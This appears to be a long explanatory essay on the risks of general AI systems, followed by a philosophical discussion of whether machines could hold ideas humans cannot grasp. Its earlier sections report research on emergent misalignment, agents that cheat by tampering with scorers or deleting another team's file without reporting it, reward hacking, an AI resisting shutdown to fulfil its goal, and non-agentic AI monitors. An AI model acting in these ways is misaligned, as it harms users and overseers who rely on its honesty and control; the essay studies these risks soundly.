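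When one system replaces many people, a single flaw can also affect all of their work. Suppose 100 clerks each handle one unusual insurance claim, and each has an independent 1% chance of mishandling it. We would expect one mistake. If 100 copies of the same model handle the claims instead, and there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that makes it mishandle such claims, the expected number of mistakes is still one, but there is a 1% chance that the copies mishandle all 100.

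A ruler who wants to imprison opponents unlawfully needs police officers, clerks and judges to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If one obedient system could do all their work, even without exceptional ability, the ruler would need far fewer people to agree. A collection of narrow systems might have the same effect, but somebody would have to build one for each job, which would take longer and be harder to hide.

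### Emergent misalignment

Developers often make a specialised tool by fine-tuning a general model, which means training it further on examples of one task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that this can change much more than how the model does that task.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as it was trained to do. It also gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for three philosophical thoughts, one such model replied that AI should enslave humans and rule the world, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

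Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. It surprised experts surveyed before publication, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, an outside researcher, called the study's methodology sound in the Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI* (2026). But the 20% figure depends heavily on which questions the researchers asked, and their original test had only eight.

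Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, but correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

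The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, giving it only a score that rewarded wrong answers. A score contains much less information than thousands of written examples, so they suspected that training was strengthening something already in the model.

The researchers separated the activity inside the network into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas, and looked for those that had become more active after the harmful training. They tested the 1,000 most promising of 2.1 million features. Ten had the strongest effect on misalignment, and the strongest of all was one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. A "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models.

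A possible explanation is that the model has learned from human writing how different kinds of characters behave. It can give consistently bad car advice by imitating a careless or malicious character, but such a character would also give bad advice about money.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a later paper by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), partly supports this. It traced similar features in four open models to web pages about villains, domination and harmful acts. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Training a model on those pages did not reliably make it misaligned, but training it on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

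Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the whole model switches to an evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar 822 test questions were to the harmful training examples. The more similar a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance from the examples and harmfulness. Models that the researchers simply told to act evil did not show this pattern.

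Li and colleagues also found that switching the training data between advice and code, without changing its content, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. They think the misalignment spreads from the training examples to similar questions, which makes it partly predictable. A language model did the scoring, and its scores agreed only moderately with human scores (a correlation of about 0.6). But the pattern held in all 12 combinations of model and data.

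The two explanations are partly compatible, since training could strengthen a harmful persona mostly in situations that resemble the training data. Neither has yet led to a reliable way to prevent the problem. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt report that blocking a persona feature during a light form of fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model kept its coding skill. But steering another model away from the persona during full fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, based on one run with steering and one without.

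Misalignment may be harder to repair than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that models recovered very quickly, but attributed much of that speed to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned repeatedly.

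A company that makes a tool out of a general model should test it well outside its intended task. A narrow program that learned from bad examples of car maintenance would give bad advice about cars, but a general model that learned from the same examples might also give dangerous advice to a customer who mentions being pregnant. The company can't easily remove the unwanted abilities, because Michaud and colleagues found that skills inside a network are often entangled.

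A careful company has less to fear, since correct examples did not cause the effect. Wang and colleagues also saw little of it after training on text people had written naturally. The problem requires neither autonomy nor great ability. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in models with only half a billion weights, which are tiny by today's standards. It arises because one network handles many subjects, so training on one can affect the others.

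### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which averages results from 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

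| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these are general models acting as agents, yet the highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so generality alone can't determine the rate. Ability doesn't explain the whole difference either, since Sol is cheaper than Astra and cheats about as rarely. How developers train their models probably matters a great deal.

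The small differences mean little because the estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself.

If the 0.8% rate held in ordinary use, a million tasks would still include 8,000 cases of cheating. Cheating may also lead to worse behavior. Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

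Narrow agents, which Gray Swan didn't test, can cheat too. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, which awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program scored more by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly than it could by finishing the race. It cheated because it was rewarded for the wrong thing, and a general agent would do the same. But the boat-racing program could do no harm outside the game, while the agent clearing space could delete another team's work.

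### Dangerous narrow tools

A system can be narrow, have no autonomy and still be very dangerous. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described a program that designed possible drugs and normally penalised molecules it predicted would be toxic. When they changed it to reward toxicity, it proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX and many unfamiliar ones that it predicted would be even more poisonous. The researchers did not make any of the molecules. Similar tools for designing proteins raise the same concern about toxins.

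The danger in this case comes from great ability at one task, but a general system could add to it. Turning a list of molecules into a weapon takes much more work and other kinds of expertise. Someone with only the design program would have to find that expertise elsewhere, but a capable general assistant might provide some of it.

A narrow tool can cause harm even when people formally make the decisions, as military targeting shows. In 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. Intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, that it was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system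 as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, a system without general capability misidentified thousands of people.

Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a tool has to search internally through possible solutions to solve a hard problem, and that a powerful search may find a solution that meets the stated criteria in a way nobody wanted. In one of his examples, a program searched for a circuit that would produce a regular electrical signal. The best circuit looked as if it shouldn't work, but it turned out to be a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them.

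That was harmless, partly because the program could only return circuits. A general tool could return plans involving people, money and laws. If someone asked it for the fastest way to reduce deaths from a disease, its answer might have a harmful side effect that the request didn't rule out. The tool would leave the decision to a person, as Karnofsky wanted, but the person might not notice the side effect in a long, complicated plan.

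Bostrom also thought that a sufficiently sophisticated search program might have to plan how to search. It might then find that more computing power would help, and a program meant to be a tool would have an instrumental goal. The danger depends on whether the program can do anything to get more computing power, so limits on what it can do remain useful even for tools.

### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

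Yann LeCun doubts that intelligent machines would seek power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people want to dominate because they evolved as a social species, in which status helped them survive and reproduce. Orangutans are highly intelligent but mostly solitary, and have little interest in ruling one another. Machines did not evolve this way, so they would not have this drive unless people built it in.

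This is a good reply to the idea that intelligence automatically brings ambition, but a weaker one to the argument about instrumental goals. Russell's coffee robot has no desire for status and resists being switched off only because it could not fetch the coffee if it were off. When Russell made this point in an online debate, LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to resist once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers would be foolish to leave out safeguards.

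Much of the disagreement is therefore about which goals developers will give their systems and how reliably they can do so. Instrumental goals such as gaining money and influence are of little use in short, limited tasks, but much more useful to a system that runs a company for years. LeCun's argument also depends on drives appearing only if somebody builds them in, but models may pick them up from human writing.

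Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical for other reasons. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because businesses have to develop applications and people have to adopt them. They think more and more of people's work will consist of controlling AI as it advances.

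In their view, risk depends largely on how people deploy a system. In their example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so the best defences are often elsewhere, such as in email filters. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, and that people can keep control without any technical breakthrough.

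The evidence on agents partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Ordinary monitoring could have caught every case in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and a company can avoid a good deal of cheating by choosing a different model. But monitoring works only if people use it, and companies often have commercial reasons to remove people from the process. The argument is also weaker for systems much more capable than their supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, so they have less to say about how to control it.

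### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have general capability but no agency. It would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals. Its world model would generate theories to explain the available data, and a second part would use those theories to work out how probable an answer is. Unlike a chatbot, which learns to imitate what people say and do, the system would learn to explain it.

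The proposal has three main uses. A Scientist AI could help researchers by suggesting theories and the experiments that would best distinguish between them. It could check AI agents' actions before they happen. It could also help people design more intelligent systems safely.

The agent that deleted another team's file shows how the checking might work. Before the deletion, the Scientist AI would consider several theories about the file and combine them:

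P(harm) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm if that theory is true)

Suppose the system estimates a 70% chance that nobody needs the file, in which case deleting it has a 1% chance of causing harm. There is a 30% chance that another team is using it, in which case the chance of harm is 90%. The total risk of harm is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 28%. If the owner accepts no more than a 5% risk, the system blocks the deletion. A system that considered only the most likely theory would have put the risk at 1% and allowed the deletion.

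Bengio and colleagues would take several precautions to stop the Scientist AI from becoming an agent. Its training objective would not depend on the results of its actions, so training would never reward it for influencing anything. It could also make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist. This matters for questions such as who will win an election, because a published forecast might persuade some people not to vote and so help bring about the predicted result.

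They also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. By contrast, they cite evidence that current models become more prone to deception with more training computation. Gray Swan's results suggest that this trend isn't universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

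Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). By July 2026, LawZero had a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would monitor other models and block them if necessary (Digital Journal, *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI*, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to $300 million, according to Fortin's *Canada et Allemagne misent jusqu’à 300 M$ sur l’IA de Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In November, Be Giant said researchers were still building the system, so the main claims about it remain untested at the scale of the best general models.

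One objection is that people could turn a Scientist AI into an agent as easily as they do a chatbot, with a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to make them rich and then carries out that action. Even if Bengio and colleagues' method prevents the system from developing its own goals, users could still use it to pursue theirs.

Another difficulty is that no system can consider every possible theory about the world, so a real one would have to approximate the ideal answer with a neural network. The guarantee applies only to the ideal answer, and the approximation might be least accurate in unusual situations, where a check on an agent's actions matters most.

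The system also needs a way to identify harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it appears impossible to define right and wrong behaviour formally without listing every case. A system that understands people well could probably recognise most obvious harms, such as deleting a colleague's work. A medical trial that endangers a few volunteers but may save many later patients would be harder to judge, since people who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about whether to go ahead.

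Even a perfect Scientist AI would still have some of the dangers of generality. An honest and accurate answer about how to make a poison would help a murderer as much as a toxicologist. The AI's owners could use it to refuse requests that would probably lead to harm, but it would have to estimate that probability from what the user chose to tell it. The owners would also have to keep other people from copying the system and removing this check.

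## Could a machine conceive what no human can understand?

A Scientist AI would help people only if they could follow its explanations. Some philosophers believe there are truths no human could ever grasp. A machine with a different kind of mind might grasp some of them, and the people using it would then have to act on ideas they couldn't judge. David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, denies that such truths exist. He thinks people can understand anything that any mind can, so a machine might think much faster than we do but could never have thoughts we were incapable of understanding.

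### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch made this argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in reply to the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, much as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. We can set out the reply in four steps:

1. Any limit on what people can understand is either a limit of speed and memory or a limit of kind, which no amount of extra speed and memory would remove.
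2. Aids such as paper and computers can remove the limits of speed and memory.
3. There are no limits of kind, because human minds are universal.
4. Therefore, people can explain whatever can be explained.

The third step, which Deutsch explained to the physicist Sean Carroll in *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, relies on two kinds of universality. One is computational universality, which Hassabis meant when he called brains approximate Turing machines. Apart from their limited speed and memory, brains can carry out any computation. Alan Turing conjectured in 1936 that nothing could compute more than a Turing machine can, and Deutsch says he himself later proved this, assuming quantum theory is true.

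Explanatory universality is the ability to create any explanation. Deutsch calls computational universality a property of hardware and explanatory universality a property of software. He thinks people are the only surviving species on Earth with explanatory universality, although Neanderthals and other extinct relatives who made campfires must have had it too.

The argument depends mostly on explanatory universality, which is much harder to define. When Carroll asked whether it had a definition as rigorous as Turing's, Deutsch said it did not and never could, because people can always invent new kinds of explanation and no fixed definition would cover them all.

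### Carrying out a program without understanding it

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, and Chinese speakers take them for sensible answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese, but hardly anyone thinks that the man does.

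If a machine understood something by running a program, a person with enough paper and time could run the same program by hand, but might still not understand it, like the man in Searle's Chinese room. Deutsch likes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. The pencil helped because Einstein could read back what he had written and reason about it. If the paper held a billion symbols that meant nothing to him, any understanding would belong to the combination of man and paper.

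A reader of Deutsch's book gives a similar example from his own childhood. In kindergarten he could have learned to carry out every logical operation a computer uses, so no calculation about semiconductors was strictly beyond him. But he would not have known what the calculations were for, and if he forgot a rule, he could not have worked it out again.

Neither example refutes Deutsch, because he doesn't claim that carrying out a computation is the same as understanding it. The child could also grow up to be a physicist, which suggests that the child lacked knowledge rather than a special kind of mind. But the examples show that computational universality alone isn't enough to establish the conclusion.

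Another gap in Hassabis's argument matters here too. A universal computer runs programs that somebody gives it, but an explainer has to create explanations. Deutsch accepts this, saying in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* that a universal machine comes with almost none of the knowledge it would need, and that creating this knowledge is the real problem.

Deutsch could still reply that engineers might add whatever a human brain lacks. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he imagines someone born without the part of the brain needed for love or for mathematical insight. The missing part would have exchanged electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so a device that computed the same signals could take its place. This argument seems right if everything the brain does is computable.

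But it also makes the conclusion much weaker. A laptop could understand quantum theory in the same sense, if somebody replaced its software with a program that understood it. Most people who ask whether we could follow a machine's ideas are asking about people with roughly the brains they have now.

### Explanations that are too long

Deutsch's first answer to the limits of time and memory is that people can extend both. They can store information outside their heads, live longer, or carry on a task over several generations.

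Suppose a machine produces a proof with a billion steps. A person reading one step a second without stopping would finish in about 32 years. A thousand people could divide the proof among themselves and finish in about 35 eight-hour days. They would then know that every step was valid, but none of them would have read more than a thousandth of the proof, and perhaps none would know why the theorem was true.

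His second answer is that good explanations come in layers. He told Walker that describing the movements of atoms cannot explain why Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. The explanation has to be about things like strategy, guns and numbers of soldiers. Deutsch's earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality*, makes a related point about memory. Someone can understand a good deal about beetles without memorising the some 600,000 known species, because one theory, such as natural selection, can replace a huge number of separate facts.

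Organizing the billion-step proof into layers could make it much easier to follow. Suppose its steps form a million small results of 1,000 steps each, the small results combine into a thousand larger ones, and those combine into the theorem. A reader who trusted the lower layers could read the top one in 17 minutes. Anyone who doubted one of the larger results could check in another 17 minutes how it follows from the smaller ones.

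This works only if the proof divides neatly, and nobody has shown that everything that can be explained does. Deutsch could fairly say that a patternless list, such as the results of a million coin tosses, contains nothing to explain. Something with a very long and tangled explanation is a harder case.

Suppose the shortest good explanation of a disease fills a million pages, and each page depends on hundreds of others. A mind that could hold all the pages in mind at once might see how they fit together. A person could look up any page but could think about only a few things at a time. Deutsch would correctly call this a limit of memory, but paper doesn't remove it, because paper adds storage and the person needs more working memory (the information a mind can use at one moment). The second step of the argument is therefore more doubtful than it looks.

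The economist Tyler Cowen put a similar objection to Deutsch in 2021, saying that he would never be able to understand the distribution of prime numbers. Deutsch replied that nobody fully understands anything. He means only that there is no barrier, so people can always understand things better than they do now.

That is a more modest claim, but constant improvement doesn't rule out a barrier. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … grows with every term but never exceeds 1. Human understanding of the disease could likewise improve every year and never reach the level needed for a useful treatment.

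### Is explaining all or nothing?

One of Deutsch's arguments for explanatory universality is that believing in a barrier to understanding is logically equivalent to believing in the supernatural. He told Cowen that whatever lay beyond such a barrier might as well be the work of Zeus.

This is a reasonable objection to the idea that some things have no explanation, but it is less convincing against the idea that some things have explanations people can't grasp. For example, a dog can't understand how a car works, even though nothing about the car is supernatural.

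A second argument comes from what Deutsch calls the principle of optimism, that everything the laws of physics don't forbid is possible with enough knowledge. He told Carroll that if people could never achieve something whatever they tried, their failure would be a regularity that scientists could test. That regularity would amount to a law of physics, so the laws of physics would forbid the thing after all.

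But something can be possible with the right knowledge even if nobody can get that knowledge. Consider a safe with a 100-digit combination. No law of physics prevents people from opening it, and anyone who knows the combination can do so in a minute. But a machine that tried a billion combinations a second would need about 3 × 10^83 years to try them all. The principle implies that knowledge would be enough to open the safe, but not that a particular kind of mind could find that knowledge.

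The remaining argument is that explaining is all or nothing, like computational universality. On this view, dogs can't understand cars because they don't explain anything, so their failure isn't evidence about creatures that do. Deutsch cites Richard Byrne's observations of wild gorillas, which slowly learn from one another how to open a difficult kind of nut. A gorilla with a disabled thumb still makes the thumb movement every time, although the movement has no effect. Deutsch infers that gorillas copy the actions without knowing what each is for.

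In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he adds that what separates people from apes must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This fits a single decisive change, but a few genetic changes could also have enlarged an existing ability.

Deutsch's favourite comparison for human explanation is with number systems. Roman numerals become unwieldy for large numbers, while a system that gives each digit a value according to its position can represent any whole number with ten symbols. A small change in the rules removed the limit. But the new system is universal only for whole numbers. It can't represent the square root of two exactly, so mathematicians had to invent other notation for that. Human explanation might similarly be unlimited in some directions and not in others.

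People also differ greatly in what they manage to understand. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, where people may be unable to total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said those without brain defects could, if they wanted to enough and learned the necessary culture as well as the facts. After having to move abroad, some of his relatives had quickly learned languages they never expected to speak.

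Languages are a favourable example for Deutsch, since nearly everyone learns at least one. Many people who badly want to understand quantum theory study it for years without much success. Deutsch could say that they had the wrong background or the wrong teachers, but then it is hard to see what evidence would count against him. He told Patel that the solvability of all interesting problems is a philosophical theory, which experiments couldn't refute. We have to judge it by the arguments, and none of them rules out a mind that can explain many things but not everything.

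### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks there are probably things that human minds can't understand. He distinguishes *problems*, which people could solve even if they haven't yet, from *mysteries*, which they never will. A rat can learn to run a complicated maze, but not one in which it has to turn right at every fork whose number is prime. People are animals too, so Chomsky expects our minds to have limits as well.

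His main reason is that the structure that makes a mind good at some things makes it bad at others. Children learn to speak from surprisingly little evidence, which Chomsky explains by saying that their minds consider only certain kinds of grammar. A child who had to consider every possible grammar would never settle on one. But the same restriction would prevent children from learning, in the ordinary way, a language with a very different kind of grammar. If scientists are similarly inclined from birth to consider certain kinds of theory, they will do well when the true theory is of that kind.

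The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this condition epistemic boundedness. He argued that people learn a new concept by guessing what it means and testing the guess, but they need other concepts to make the guess. The simplest concepts must therefore be inborn, and people can think only thoughts they can build from them.

Even if Fodor is right, the limit may not be severe. Twenty-six letters are enough to write every book in English, and two symbols are enough to write any computer program, so a small stock of simple concepts might be enough for every theory. But a person can spell a word without knowing what it means, and a description built from inborn concepts might likewise fail to convey the idea it describes.

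Deutsch gave Walker an example that works as a reply to both men. In 1900 nobody would have predicted that the properties of the uranium atom would make it possible to generate plentiful electricity. A machine built then that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Any mind restricted to a fixed range of ideas will eventually reach a dead end, and Deutsch sees no sign that people have. But the machine might not have noticed its dead end either. It would have gone on improving steam engines and might have concluded that nothing better was possible.

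Colin McGinn made the idea more precise in 1989 by defining a mind as *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp" of it. This definition excludes things that nobody can know for other reasons, such as events too far away for their light to have reached us, and questions that people could answer but never will, for lack of time or money.

McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We know about our experiences by introspection and about brains by observing them, and he thinks neither method gives us a concept of the property that links brains to experiences. He thinks the link has an ordinary scientific explanation that another kind of mind might find easy. Since he doesn't regard the link as supernatural, Deutsch's comparison with Zeus doesn't apply to him.

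Daniel Dennett objected to the inference from animals' cognitive limits to human ones. He argued that a monkey isn't puzzled by how brains produce consciousness because it can't understand the question, whereas people can. *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure* (2016) replies that this objection applies only to limits involving language, and that the analogy with animals' non-linguistic limits still holds.

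I think the analogy with animals shows that closure is possible, but we can't use it to identify which questions are mysteries. Being puzzled by a question for centuries is weak evidence that it's a mystery, because people were also puzzled for centuries about the nature of life.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel defends the broader claim in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there may be aspects of reality people could never conceive of, whether or not we have any idea where they lie. *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos* (Thomas) describes Nagel as refusing to "cut reality down to our size" by tying what exists to what we can know.

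Nagel asks us to imagine people who all have a permanent mental age of nine. They can talk, reason and discover many things, but they can never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If one of them, a philosopher, said that they could conceive of everything real, we would know that the philosopher was wrong. Beings more capable than us might likewise know that a human philosopher was wrong to say this about humans.

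*Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* formulates the view that Nagel opposes as a "conceivability thesis", which holds that if something exists, it must be possible for one of us to conceive that it exists. "One of us" means someone whose mental capacities are not much greater or smaller than Nagel's. Deutsch therefore couldn't defend the thesis by appealing to hardware added to people's brains, because people with greatly improved brains would no longer count as "us".

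Nagel's target was Donald Davidson, who had argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that a system of concepts wholly different from ours makes no sense. Davidson's argument has roughly these steps:

1. To have a system of concepts is to have a language in which to express it.
2. A wholly different system would therefore be a language that we couldn't translate at all, although much of what its speakers said was true.
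3. We have no understanding of what makes sentences in a foreign language true that doesn't depend on translating them.
4. We could therefore have no grounds for saying that such a language existed.

The third step draws on the logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of truth for German should imply, for example, that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Here, "snow is white" is a translation of "Schnee ist weiss". If we couldn't translate any German, we couldn't write any statement like this, and we might wonder whether German was a language at all.

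Davidson also considers languages that we can translate only in part. To work out what their speakers mean, we have to assume that they are right about most things and agree with us about much. If they then say something that seems bizarre, they may have a different concept or just a different belief, and we have no clear way to tell which.

If a machine emitted only a stream of numbers and nobody could interpret any of them, we would have little reason to think they expressed ideas. Davidson's argument is a good objection to the claim that such a machine has a profound philosophy we cannot translate.

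But a machine would more likely discuss most subjects in ordinary English and occasionally have an idea that nobody could follow. If it used that idea to design an engine that worked, we would have good evidence that the idea was worth having. Davidson's argument doesn't show that we could translate everything such a machine thought.

Nagel's example is also of this partial kind, since adults and nine-year-olds share most of their concepts. Nagel and Davidson can therefore both be largely right. Nagel conflicts more directly with Deutsch, who has to say either that permanent nine-year-olds are impossible or that they lack only time and memory. Nagel hasn't shown that people are in the same position as these nine-year-olds, but the example seems coherent, and Deutsch needs an argument that it isn't.

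Nagel's question about what it is like to be a bat concerns a different limit. According to The New York Review of Books, we could know everything about how a bat's sonar works and still have no idea what the bat's experience is like. A machine might have experiences we couldn't imagine, if machines have experiences at all, but that wouldn't prevent us from understanding its theories.

### A theory that nobody can grasp

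Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understanding". One is having an accurate and coherent account of something. The other is having an intuitive grasp of a theory, which we can have even if the theory is false. The two can come apart, which gives four possible situations:

| Can people produce the true theory? | Can they grasp a theory intuitively? | Example |
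|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, the true one | The Earth goes round the Sun |
| Yes | No | Possibly quantum mechanics |
| No | Yes, but a false one | McGinn's view of philosophers who think they have explained consciousness |
| No | No | McGinn's view of everyone else |

Physicists can use the equations of quantum mechanics to predict how particles behave, even if nobody can picture a particle in two places at once. Vlerick and Boudry think the true theory of consciousness might be similar. McGinn describes how baffling the connection between brain and mind feels, but they think this suggests at most that we couldn't grasp the theory intuitively, not that scientists couldn't find it. They add that intuition can change, since the idea that the Earth moves once seemed absurd.

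This is a good reply to McGinn, although Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that it doesn't show the human mind is unlimited. It also implies that a machine could leave people in the second situation much more often than physics has, with theories they could test and use but not grasp.

Quantum mechanics is a mild case because its basic equations are short, and physicists can work out when they apply. If a machine's theory of a disease consisted of a billion equations, doctors could check its predictions against their patients, but it would be much harder to tell when the theory was about to fail. Deutsch holds that understanding always means having an explanation, so he would probably say that the doctors had a useful instrument but did not yet understand the disease.

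### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three ways a mind could far exceed ours. Sotala summarises them in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* A *speed* superintelligence thinks faster than people do. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing system. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

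Deutsch can accept speed and collective superintelligence, and disagrees with Bostrom only about quality superintelligence. A mind that worked 10,000 times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 53 minutes, but people could have the same thoughts if they had 10,000 times as long.

Bostrom's evidence for differences of quality includes animals that can't match human abilities even after intensive training by people, and human conditions that impair a particular ability, such as some people's difficulty with social situations. Sotala points out that in each case two minds get the same chances to observe and learn, but one of them can't use what it observes to predict which actions will succeed. This is a useful test because it doesn't require anyone to describe the superior mind's concepts. But it doesn't prove that a difference is one of kind, since a mind with too little working memory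 might fail it too.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have, all of which increase with more or better computers. None involves a new kind of concept, so we can ask how far people could compensate for lacking each one.

| Digital advantage | What it allows | How people could compensate |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Reading several books in seconds | Read summaries, or divide up the reading |
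| Faster internal processing | Much more thinking in the same time | Take longer, or use more people |
| Larger working memory and better memorisation | Using far more information at once | Partly, with notes and explanations in layers |
| Moving between computers | Upgrading to better hardware | Use better tools, but keep the same brain |
| Perfect copying | Creating another expert with the same memories | Teach each student from the beginning |
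| Sharing experience directly | Many copies learning from what one has done | Talk, write and demonstrate |

Greater speed and copying could lead to Bostrom's first two kinds of superintelligence, speed and collective. Working memory is harder to classify, because having more of it might also make a mind's thinking different in quality. If an explanation makes sense only to a mind that can consider a million facts together, anyone with a smaller working memory is in much the same position as someone who lacks the concept.

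The ability to copy knowledge directly also matters. Deutsch told Cowen that people can't download a program from someone else's brain, so they have to watch what the other person does and guess the purpose. A group of people can therefore hold a great deal of knowledge that no member fully understands. Identical machines could copy whatever one of them had learned to all the others.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that machines may form different abstractions from ours. People think a great deal but communicate slowly, so they have to compress what they know into simple ideas. Machines that exchange huge amounts of data have less need to do this. If Lawrence is right, a machine's explanations might not come in the convenient layers that Deutsch relies on. Models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, so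 developers might be able to train a machine to translate its ideas into ours. However, a translation that left out most of the detail could omit something important.

### Four claims about human limits

People who say that a machine could or couldn't go beyond us may have any of four claims in mind:

1. A machine can never form a concept that people don't already have.
2. People could in principle follow any idea that a machine had.
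3. People could follow it in practice.
4. People could have found it themselves.

None of these philosophers gives a reason to accept the first claim. People form new concepts themselves, such as that of a gene, which nobody had in 1800. Deutsch believes that any true AGI would create new explanations just as people do, so even he would reject the claim. Fodor's theory would restrict a machine to combinations of the concepts it started with, but the machine might start with different concepts from ours.

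The second claim is Deutsch's, and its plausibility depends on what "in principle" allows. If it allows engineers to rebuild people's brains without limit, the claim is probably true but has little bearing on people as they are. If it allows people only their present brains, with paper, computers and as many generations as they need, the claim remains open. Nobody has produced an idea that we know humans cannot understand, but it is hard to see how anyone could recognise one.

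The third claim is false for sufficiently long explanations, as the billion-step proof shows. Machines could produce explanations too long for a person to follow well before any machine's intelligence differed from ours in quality. Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent if it outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, which is at least 100,000 years of expert work. Someone who could absorb that work a thousand times as fast as the experts produced it would still need at least a century.

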